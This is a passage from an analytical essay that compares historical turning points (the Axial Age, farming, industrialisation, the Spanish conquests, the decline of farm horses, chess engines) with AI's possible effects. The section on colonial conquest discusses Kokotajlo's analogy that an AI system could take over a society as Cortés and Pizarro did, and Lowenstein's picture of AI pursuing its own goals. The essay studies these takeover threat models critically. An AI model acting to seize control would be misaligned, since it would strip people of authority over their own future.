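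The failure of Jaspers's dates shows how a convincing story of a sudden, worldwide rupture can come from examining only the places and periods it describes. It doesn't refute the claim about AI. Testing the "AI-xial Age" in the same way would mean listing its traits, dating each one separately, and including countries that hardly use AI. If people's sense of being special had been fading since 1950, or had faded just as much where AI was rare, AI would be an unlikely cause.

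### What ones and zeros leave out

Jaspers's main claim was about reflection. Mullins and colleagues accept that they couldn't measure changes in ways of thinking directly, so they measured the beliefs and institutions that should have followed from them. A defender of Jaspers can fairly reply that this didn't test his main claim, but must then accept that the revolution in thought had no regular effect on law, religion or government.

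Recording only whether a trait was present or absent is also a crude measure. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a study of 60 societies which found that all of them approved of the same seven kinds of behaviour, such as returning favours and helping one's family. A trait that nearly every society has can't mark a turning point, so finding moral norms early isn't very surprising. The early dates for formal law are stronger evidence against Jaspers. The Hittites, who ruled much of Turkey in the Bronze Age, already had laws for the whole population, though these did not treat everyone equally.

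Another paper from the Seshat team, published in *Nature* in 2019, met a more serious objection. The team reported that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached around a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues checked the team's computer code in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. For 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent, the databank had no information on whether such gods were present, and the team had counted them all as absences. It therefore dated Hawaii's moralising gods, for example, to when Europeans arrived and wrote about them. When Beheim and colleagues analysed only the known cases, the result reversed and the gods came first. Moving each first appearance back by just a century also reversed it.

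The team retracted the paper and, according to Retraction Watch, agreed that the findings were less robust than it had claimed. It later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in which it maintains that the main findings still hold. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland separately objected to how the team coded historical evidence and said it was unclear how much expert historians had taken part. Turchin answered in *They call it coding errors* that Slingerland heads a rival database, which is true but does not change the fact that data were missing.

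This problem weakens the test of the Axial Age less than it might seem to. Written evidence nearly always lags behind belief. If people held a belief in 1500 BCE and nobody wrote it down until 700 BCE, the record will wrongly seem to support Jaspers. Mullins and colleagues found the traits earlier than his theory allows, even with such gaps in his favour. The opposite error, where a coder reads too much into thin evidence, could mean Jaspers was right after all. This may have happened with India. Mullins and colleagues credit Hindu thought with moral norms from the early second millennium BCE, but scholars usually date the oldest Vedic hymns to the second half of that millennium, and people passed them on orally for centuries.

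### Farming, iron and horses

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compares the main explanations for why societies became larger and more complex, using Seshat data on 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. The team measured complexity by a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. To find the best predictors, they tested all 131,072 (2¹⁷) combinations of 17 variables, each representing a theory. The variables included irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, human sacrifice, moralising gods, crop yields and weapons.

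A good predictor had to improve the forecast of what a society would be like a century later, given what it was already like. This is a harder test than correlation, because large states tend to have roads, coins and armies at the same time.

Two kinds of variable passed for all three measures. One was farming, both how much the fields yielded and how long people in the region had farmed. The other was military technology, and the joint spread of iron and cavalry had by far the strongest effect. Trade, irrigation, money and religion had weak effects, inconsistent ones or none. The best equation for a society's size is:

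Scale(t+1) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale(t) − 0.04 Scale(t)² + 0.10 Agri(t) + 0.00002 AgriLag(t) + 0.16 IronCav(t) + error

Here t is time in centuries, Agri is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, AgriLag is the number of years since the region took up farming, and IronCav goes from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry have both arrived. Scale is logarithmic, so one more point means a society about ten times as large. Iron and cavalry together add 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 points in the first century, which makes a society roughly twice as large (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1) as it would otherwise have been. Having farmed for five thousand years adds only 0.1 points a century.

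The squared term slows growth as a society gets bigger, so the model predicts a rise to a higher level and then a long pause. The historical record looks similar. Empires of more than 3 million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region, and the largest empires then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder. So a technology can cause a real break without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

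This is good evidence for soft determinism but not for hard determinism. Turchin and colleagues also studied 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, and 23 per cent had produced no state of 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE. The Aztecs had effective weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, probably because they had no transport animals and had to move soldiers and maize on foot.

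It is less clear that the weapons themselves were the cause. Turchin and colleagues use military technology partly as a proxy for the intensity of warfare, so the deeper cause could be rivalry between societies, with iron and horses as its means. Their best answer to this objection is that stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented cavalry, and agrarian states such as China then had to adopt it. *Rise of the war machines*, another Seshat study, similarly found that a state's population, territory and quality of government played no major role in how its military technology developed. This history offers some support to readers who already accept that competition makes organisations adopt AI, since societies that faced mounted enemies had little choice but to adopt horses.

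In a separate analysis, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) concluded that warfare and the resources to sustain it also drove the rise of moralising religions. If so, the change in values that Jaspers put first was partly a result of material changes. But these studies share one databank, Seshat, and many of the same researchers. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, finds that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on Seshat. Agreement among those six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent teams would be.

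### How slowly farming spread

Farming is the oldest change that could count as a break in how people lived. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen regions independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages after the climate steadied at the end of the last Ice Age. Towns, political hierarchies and greater wealth inequality usually followed.

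The shift to farming was very slow. In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming had spread across Europe at an average of about one kilometre a year. Farming took some three thousand years to get from Greece to Britain. In the data of Turchin and colleagues, the most common gap between farming and the first large state is two thousand years.

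In *The False Calm Before Steam*, the economist Brad DeLong estimates the value of the world's technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. His index includes population because, before modern times, better methods mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. If the population quadruples and income stays the same, the index doubles. DeLong's figures, which he calls guesses, put the index at 0.062 in 8000 BCE and 0.081 in 3000 BCE, a rise of about 30 per cent in five thousand years.

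Farming therefore easily passes the tests of breadth and irreversibility. It reached almost every part of life, and a population that depends on wheat can't go back to hunting without most of its members starving. But the change was too slow for anyone alive at the time to detect a rupture. If AI's effects came at a similar pace, people would have hundreds of generations to respond.

### Six measures of the industrial revolution

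The industrial revolution is the best-documented turning point. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser found six measures of human wellbeing and power that researchers could estimate back to 1000 BCE.

| Measure | Before about 1800 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 |
| Output per person (1990 dollars) | About 90 to 200 | 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 |
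| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A minority |
| Energy used per person | Very slow rise | Steep rise |
| Capacity to make war | Tiny by modern standards | Planes, tanks and nuclear weapons |
| Share of people living in democracies | Close to zero | Steep rise |

All six curves bend sharply soon after 1800, with extreme poverty falling and the other five measures rising. The curves show no comparable change in the previous 2,800 years, even during the worst disasters. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed almost a tenth of the world's people, but it left no lasting bend in any of the curves.

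The growth rate of output per person rose too, which makes this a break in trend. If output per person was 200 dollars in 1800 and 300 in 1850, which is Muehlhauser's figure, it grew by about 0.8 per cent a year. It grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1850 to 1900, and 2.3 per cent over the twentieth century.

The six measures have gaps, most of which Muehlhauser points out. He found no long-run data on how happy people felt or on the quality of their relationships. He also wanted to chart slavery but gave up for lack of estimates. The figures on energy and war come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the most developed parts of the East and West. The democracy ratings begin in 1800, so the zeros before then are assumptions. Muehlhauser mostly leaves out the farming revolution because it happened before written records. He also warns that industrialisation may not have caused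 everything that changed at the same time.

The choice of measure affects even the date of the industrial turning point. Muehlhauser places it shortly after 1800. DeLong places it at 1870, a century after James Watt's steam engine, because on his index technology improved by 0.17 per cent a year from 1500 to 1770, 0.33 per cent from 1770 to 1870, and at least 2.1 per cent after that. Elsewhere in the same essay, he gives 0.45 per cent for the period before 1870.

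### Britain's gradual revolution

Economic historians used to think that growth in Britain, where industrialisation began, had accelerated suddenly. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts revised this in 1985 to about 0.5 per cent. Cotton and iron had grown very fast, but they were a small part of the economy, and Deane and Cole had given them too much weight.

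Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later extended the estimates back to 1270. They found that income per person grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1870. Growth more than doubled but remained very low.

Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

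years. At 0.1 per cent a year this is about 690 years, at 2 per cent it is 35, and at 30 per cent it is a little over two and a half. For early nineteenth-century Britain, the older estimate means that incomes doubled in about 44 years and the revised one means about 140. On the first estimate, people could have watched their country become twice as rich within their own lifetimes. On the second, they could not.

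The revision supports people who expect AI's effects to be slow, since the industrial revolution took generations to show up in national income. An economist in 1810 who had only national income figures could easily have missed it. The revision therefore also helps people who expect a large change later, because it means that weak growth today is little evidence against one.

### Has growth moved through faster and faster modes?

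In papers from 2000 onwards, the economist Robin Hanson concludes from these numbers that history is a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. By his rounded figures, total human output doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and every 900 years when they farmed, and has doubled about every 15 years since industry spread. These figures include population growth.

The move to farming made growth more than 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. If another change of similar size happened, a doubling time of 15 years would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks machines that can do human work are the most likely cause of such a change.

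David Roodman proposed a smoother version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He fitted one equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He assumed a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output, so the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to output, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5, and the total stays below 200 years no matter how many follow. Output would therefore become infinite on a definite date. In the fitted model, the median date is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output and treats the result as a sign that growth like this is unstable.

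The loop broke in the last century or so, because richer people had fewer children instead of more. World output has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the two decades before. AI could close the loop again. If machines could do research, extra output could pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas without the twenty years it takes to raise a child.

Both arguments rest on thin evidence. Hanson generalises from only two changes of mode, which are too few to show whether there will be a third or how large it would be. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objects that figures for ancient output are often little better than guesses, and that the data fit a single jump around the industrial revolution about as well as they fit a long acceleration. DeLong's figures illustrate the difficulty, with technology improving by 0.060 per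 cent a year from 1000 BCE to 150 CE, by only 0.007 per cent a year for the next 650 years, and then by 0.056 per cent. Roodman's model allows for random shocks, but a near-pause of 650 years would be a large shock.

The theory of the feedback loop is more persuasive than the curves. It offers a reason why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up, and it identifies what would have to change for it to speed up again. The forecast then depends mainly on whether AI can replace researchers and the other workers needed to produce output, which ancient history can't settle.

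### Estimates for AI

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the lowest of the well-known estimates. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do within ten years, 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14.4 per cent. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66 per cent over the decade. With some extra investment, output would rise by about 1 per cent over the same period, or 0.1 per cent a year.

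In the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other figures into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of added productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. They also estimated that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year if it did for productivity what electricity and then computers did in the United States. Goldman Sachs had suggested in 2023 that generative AI could add almost 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, once firms used it widely. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found it plausible that advanced AI could bring "explosive" economic growth of 30 per cent a year within this century.

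The table adds each estimate to ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. It treats productivity and output alike, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Added growth (points a year) | Total growth (per cent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.7 | 2.7 | 26 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 3.5 | 20 |
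| Explosive growth | 28 | 30 | 2.6 |

The first three estimates would be welcome gains, but they would be similar to those from earlier technologies and wouldn't amount to a new mode of growth. Explosive growth would be a larger break than industrialisation. The estimates differ almost entirely because of what each author assumes AI can do. Acemoglu starts from a fixed list of tasks that the AI of the early 2020s could help with, whereas Davidson asks what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, including the research that improves them. Systems in 2026 are far more capable than those Acemoglu considered, so his figure is probably too low, though that doesn't make 30 per cent growth likely.

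The main obstacle to explosive growth is work that machines can't speed up. Suppose AI makes 95 per cent of the work in an economy instant and free, but the other 5 per cent still needs people at their present pace. If everyone moves to the remaining work, output can rise 20-fold, as much as 2 per cent annual growth would bring in about 150 years. Output then stops rising until somebody finds a way to speed up the last 5 per cent. This steep climb and plateau would resemble the effect of cavalry on empires. Continuing growth at 30 per cent would require machines to take over the last few tasks as well, or keep finding ways around them.

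### Who worked, owned and ruled

Farming and industry changed people's lives, but people remained central to both work and authority. This limits what we can learn about AI from either transition.

Most people lost a good deal of power because of farming. Whitehouse and colleagues report that human sacrifice occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of small-scale societies in the Seshat data but in more than 80 per cent of middle-sized ones, the chiefdoms and early states that farming made possible. Many of these middle-sized societies also had slaves and a king who claimed to be divine. But those who lost their freedom lost it to human masters, who needed them to plough the fields and build the temples.

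Whitehouse and colleagues also use that need to partly explain why harsh rule later softened. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take this protection away. If they are right, past recoveries from the rule of god-kings offer little comfort, because they depended on rulers who couldn't manage without their subjects.

Industrial machines took the livelihoods of particular groups, such as Britain's cotton handloom weavers, whose number fell from around 240,000 in 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850. People still had to tend and repair the power looms that replaced them, and to manage the mills. Great Britain's population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, and the growing economy still depended on human work. Ownership shifted from landed families towards manufacturers. Political power spread more widely, with the share of people living in democracies, the sixth of Muehlhauser's measures, rising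 from almost nothing.

Some writers find this record reassuring. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that none was a true singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually brought each under control. He expects human work to reorganise around judgement, trust and responsibility, much as industrialisation created mechanics and managers. He isn't certain of this, and proposes checking whether labour markets, schools and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months.

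The seven past recoveries are real, but none involved a machine that could also do the new jobs. When looms took over weaving, people moved to work that looms couldn't do. Whether AI will leave such work, and for how many people, is disputed, so the past recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem.

The historical record doesn't support those who expect displacement either. Industrialisation shows that growth can change abruptly, but not that people lose their place when it does. If an economy doubled every three years while people still ran its firms and ministries and could still stop its machines, that would be the largest break in economic history, but people would not have lost their authority.

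## Colonial conquest and the end of horse labour as comparisons

To show how a group loses its central place, writers on AI mostly use the peoples of the Americas after 1492 and the working horse. Farming and industry cannot show this, because they transformed human life but left people at work and in charge.

An analogy like this is informative if the two cases share a mechanism. A shared outcome isn't enough, because nobody yet knows the outcome for AI. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse made a similar point about scientific models. Physicists compared gas molecules to billiard balls because both move and collide, and the collisions explain pressure. It doesn't matter that molecules lack the balls' colours, because colour plays no part in producing pressure. So someone who compares AI to the Spanish conquerors has to say which steps led to the conquest and find a counterpart for each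 in the case of AI. They should also look at places where the same steps failed.

### Two versions of the conquest analogy

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws on the conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that a small group with a modest lead in technology and cunning has sometimes taken over a far larger society within a few years, so an AI system might do so too. He warns that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After critics pointed to the role of disease, he added that such a takeover may require the society to be in turmoil already.

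The economics writer Noah Smith describes a slower process in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), arguing that humanity's future is now mostly outside its control. According to Huxiu's Chinese account of the essay (2026), he compares people who ask whether AI will take their jobs to a Sioux in 1840 who wonders whether settlers will take his bison. The settlers will take the bison, but they will also build a whole new economy on his land. Native peoples soon mastered guns and horses, but they couldn't match the Europeans' companies, shipyards and bureaucracies. Smith argues that millions of them survived, but that they lost control of their future on the day the Europeans landed.

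### How the conquests worked

Kokotajlo's own figures undermine the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo gives Hernán Cortés about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies for the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Its leaders first fought Cortés, then decided he was more useful as a partner. The historian Ross Hassig sees the conquest as largely a Mesoamerican war that Tlaxcala and other states fought for their own reasons.

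Smallpox arrived in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. It also killed rulers allied with Cortés, who gained influence by helping to choose their successors. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro landed with 168 soldiers in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother. An epidemic had probably killed their father, the previous Inca ruler. Despite the epidemic and civil war, an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

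In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the conquest mainly to disease and divisions among Indigenous peoples, with steel weapons as a further cause. Camilla Townsend thinks such accounts underrate technology. In her view, it also helps explain why Indigenous groups allied with the Spaniards, whose weapons and ships made them look likely to win.

European technology was not enough to conquer every region. The Mapuche of southern Chile drove the Spaniards out of most of their territory around 1600 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. In West Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed many Europeans, and for centuries they held little more than coastal forts.

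Even after winning battles, the Spaniards needed about half a century to build the institutions that gave them control of the countryside. At first they ruled through local lords and granted individual Spaniards the tribute and labour of particular communities. Royal officials and priests followed. In the 1570s the viceroy of Peru moved much of the Indigenous population into new towns and drafted men for the silver mines at Potosí.

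| Cause | In Mexico and Peru | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Killed rulers and much of the population but spared most Spaniards | None as a side effect; an AI system would have to cause a disaster or exploit one |
| Local allies | Supplied most of the soldiers, in order to defeat a rival | Close: firms and governments adopt AI to beat competitors |
| Internal division | Civil war in Peru, resentful subject cities in Mexico | Close: rivalry between states and between companies |
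| Technology | Steel, horses and ocean-going ships | Partial: AI may far outperform people, but people own and run the machines |
| Later institutions | Tribute, resettlement and forced labour under Spanish law | Mostly missing: AI systems can't own property or hold office in their own right |

The closest parallel between colonial conquest and AI is that divided groups may ally with a newcomer against each other. Tlaxcala's choice to side with the Spaniards against the Aztecs was reasonable, since the Aztecs were a known enemy and the Spaniards were few, but the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed. A company that hands its decisions to AI to keep up with a rival could be making the same kind of mistake.

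The history of the Great Plains is a better comparison for gradual dependence, because each step could benefit the people who took it and still be hard to undo. According to *On Historical Thinking; Thinking about Technology*, horses and guns brought Plains peoples wealth and military strength, perhaps for more than a century. But they needed traders for ammunition and grass for their herds. Groups that turned to hunting bison grew fewer crops, which weakened women's power and made the food supply less secure. The trade routes also brought disease and settlers.

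This history also contradicts Smith's timing. The Comanche dominated the southern Plains well into the nineteenth century, and in 1868 the Lakota and their allies forced the United States to abandon a line of forts. Pekka Hämäläinen argues in *Indigenous Continent* (2022) that Native nations controlled most of North America for centuries after Columbus. Their defeat depended on later developments, including epidemics, railways and the slaughter of the bison, so it is hard to argue that the first landing settled the outcome.

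### What the conquered kept and regained

Indigenous government survived the conquests. Tlaxcala kept its own council and won privileges from the Spanish crown. James Lockhart, who studied documents in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, found that local Indigenous states remained units of government and landholding for generations under Spanish rule. More than a million people still speak Nahuatl, and several million speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire. In 2005 Bolivians elected Evo Morales, an Aymara, as president.

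The US census counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people described themselves as wholly or partly American Indian or Alaska Native, though much of the recent increase comes from changes in how people identify. Tribes run their own governments and courts. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, so Oklahoma had been wrongly prosecuting tribal members there for serious crimes.

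These recoveries show that a conquered people can regain some authority. But they came through states and courts that the conquerors had founded, and no one could have restored the world of 1491. They also took centuries and relied on arguments about rights that the conquerors' descendants could be persuaded to accept.

What the conquerors wanted also mattered. The Spaniards needed workers and tribute, so they had reason to preserve Indigenous communities. Settlers in the United States mostly wanted land, and the government removed the people who lived on it. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions look after the people they need. But being needed can provide little protection. The Spanish crown needed its miners at Potosí and still forced them to work in deadly conditions.

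One case, that of the Crow nation, comes close to an ontological rupture. The Point's *On Preservation* discusses *Radical Hope* (2006), in which the philosopher Jonathan Lear writes about Plenty Coups, the last Crow chief. The government had confined the Crow to a reservation in 1884. Plenty Coups would not tell his biographer about anything that happened after the buffalo were gone, except that "the hearts of my people fell to the ground". The Crow survived, but Lear argues that they had lost the practices that gave their ideas of courage and honour meaning. A man could no longer be brave in battle or fail to be, because there were no battles. The case is a warning that people might lose this kind of meaning even if AI left them safe and well fed, although hunger and confinement, rather than a cleverer rival, ended the Crow's way of life.

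### Leontief's horses

The comparison with horses comes from a chapter by Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces the chapter. Leontief argued that industrial machines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, so demand for mental work rose, and wages rose with it. Because computers take over the guiding too, he concluded that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses had when tractors arrived. He argued that displaced workers had no more guarantee of another job than displaced horses had, and that accepting lower wages could only delay the change, as cutting horses' oat rations could have delayed the switch to tractors.

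His forecast has not come true so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an economist's essay, notes that American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since, and that median real wages haven't fallen.

Horses, though, had also remained in demand despite many such forecasts. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to make most horses unnecessary. Railways cut the coaching trade between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 daily coaches in 1830 to one in 1833. But the railways carried so much more traffic that they needed horses at both ends of the line, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to a passage in Equitable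 Growth's *Must-Read*. The petrol engine eventually replaced horses at nearly every task, whereas canals and railways had each replaced them at only one kind.

### A fall that took forty years

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million, about 89 per cent below the peak. The table's counts for 1920 to 1950 come from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, and the rest come from Olmstead and Rhode.

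| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 | 97% |

The first small, agile tractor went on sale in 1913, but the number of horses and mules didn't fall to half its peak until 1943. Early tractors could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which could, appeared in 1924, and tractors with rubber tyres followed in 1932. In 1940 more than half of farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, while fewer than one in twenty had a tractor but no horses or mules.

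Horses also became cheaper as demand for them fell, which slowed the change. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. Olmstead and Rhode found that tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South, where the animals competed with tractors.

Farmers' investment changed much faster than the number of horses. By the mid-1920s horses made up only about 15 to 30 per cent of new pulling power in most years. Breeders in the main horse-raising states had withdrawn about two thirds of their registered stallions and jacks within a decade. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and more than 12 by 1935. In 1930 the total number of horses was falling only gradually, but the number of foals already showed that farmers would stop relying on horses. For human work, the equivalent measure is how many beginners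 employers hire and train.

### When a horse cost more than it earned

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better at everything, it is still worth leaving people the tasks where its lead is smallest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this didn't keep horses employed. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor's lead is smaller in ploughing, so the horse should plough.

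If the farmer has three acres to plough, the tractor working alone needs three fifths of the day and has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day. If p is the price of a ton-mile and c the daily cost of keeping the horse, the farmer gains by keeping it only if

10p > c

Comparative advantage determines which job a worker should do, but not whether the job pays enough to live on. A farmer whose horse costs 70 cents a day will keep it if it earns a dollar a day hauling at 10 cents a ton-mile. If motor transport pushes the price down to 5 cents, the horse earns 50 cents and the farmer sells it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is the same at both prices.

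The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they still needed stabling, veterinary care and their owners' time. Government experts estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours of animal care a year. Feed crops also took up about 93 million acres at their peak in 1915. In a Hoover Institution interview, the historian Matthew Lowenstein says that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep giving them so much land. Human wages could likewise fall below the cost of living if AI lowers pay faster than prices, and formal models of wages leave open whether it will.

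The same tractors did the work of about 1.7 million farm workers by 1960. But people who left the land could take jobs in factories and offices, which horses couldn't.

### Property, votes and customers

Leontief himself gave the usual reply to the horse comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He joked in 1983 that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and public payments to supplement wages.

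Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, add that people can own capital and live on the income, though ownership is very unequal. Unlike horses, people are also customers, so firms have to make what they will pay for, and some customers want a human nurse or actor. Horses kept a few jobs where customers want a horse in particular, such as racing and pony rides. The United States had 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation.

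Smith replies that jobs like these last only while the customers have money. People own all the property now, but he expects highly intelligent AI systems to find a way to change that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest why the systems might succeed. Votes and property rights may be secure partly because institutions need the people who hold them.

Horses never had property or votes, so they can't help settle this. The conquests offer some evidence. American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots and opening the remaining land to settlers. By 1934 they had 48 million. Most of this loss was legal, under laws made by a Congress that few Native Americans could vote for. But in Mexico, Indigenous towns defended their land in Spanish courts for centuries and sometimes won. Property is less safe when somebody else writes the law.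 The counter-reply is plausible, but neither analogy tests it, because neither includes a group that owned nearly everything, wrote the laws and bought most of what the economy produced.

### Who takes the farmer's place

Leontief's version of the horse analogy supports only the conclusion that demand for a whole kind of labour can collapse after a century of growth. It concerns work, not control, because farmers owned both the horses and the tractors and still decided what to plant. The fall in the number of horses also has no direct human parallel, because owners decided how many to breed and no one has that control over the human population.

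Lowenstein instead compares AI to the farmer, with its own goals and the power to decide how much land to leave for creatures it doesn't need. Humans would then lose authority, and what happened to horses shows how badly they could fare. But the analogy assumes AI is already in this position, so it can't show that AI will reach it.

The conquests show how an outsider can gain power by allying with one side in a quarrel and becoming indispensable. But AI systems are less clearly outsiders than the Spaniards, who came with their own ambitions, king and laws, because companies build these systems and can retrain them. If AI systems come to pursue aims of their own, Tlaxcala's mistake will be a useful warning. As long as they pursue their owners' aims, an alliance with them is an alliance with their owners, and the analogy describes some people gaining power over others.

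## Chess, Go and mathematics: what happens when machines become better

AI has overtaken the best people in chess, Go and, since 2026, much of mathematics, and historians can date each change fairly closely. Unlike the displacement of Aztec rulers and farm horses, these cases involve AI directly, so they show what else people lose, if anything, when they are no longer the most able.

### Chess since 1997

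In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Six games were weak evidence that the machine was stronger, and IBM declined a rematch. By the end of 2006 little doubt remained, because the commercial program Deep Fritz had beaten the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2.

People remained useful for longer than that. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and engines (chess-playing programs), ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The benefit of adding a person to an engine has since shrunk to almost nothing. Correspondence chess allows engines, and nearly every game in recent finals of its world championship has ended in a draw, which suggests that the players can rarely improve on the engine's moves. So chess meets the strict test of lost ability,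 in which adding a person no longer helps, but this took a decade or two after Deep Blue.

People kept playing chess after machines became better at it. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are idle, and the growth owes a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Audiences grew too. Between March and August 2020, people watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, four times as much as in the previous six months. Nearly all of them were watching human players, and hardly anyone watches the engе games that run online around the clock, although the engines play at a far higher standard.

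World championship prize money has fallen in real terms, although top players can now also earn money from online events and streaming. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for 3 million dollars in 1990, which is more than 7 million in 2024 money, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for 2.5 million in 2024. Engines are probably not the main reason for the fall. The Cold War had made the earlier matches a contest of national prestige, and rival organisations disputed the title from 1993 to 2006.

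Engines changed how professionals work much more than they changed the audience. Players use them to prepare opening moves, which they memorise. After DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017, several leading players, including the champion Magnus Carlsen, began to advance the pawns at the edge of the board more often, as AlphaZero did. Memorised preparation can also make games dull. All twelve of the slower games in Carlsen's 2018 title match were draws. Carlsen later gave up the title and promoted "freestyle" chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless.

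Cheating became easy, since a chess program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in France. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he suspected of cheating. Nobody has produced evidence that Niemann cheated in that game. Organisers now search players and delay broadcasts.

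Players and commentators defer to engines about which move is best, so people have lost authority over that question. But people still decide the rules, the calendar and who counts as champion. With Freestyle chess, for example, players changed the game to suit themselves when engines had made the old one less fun.

### Go since 2016

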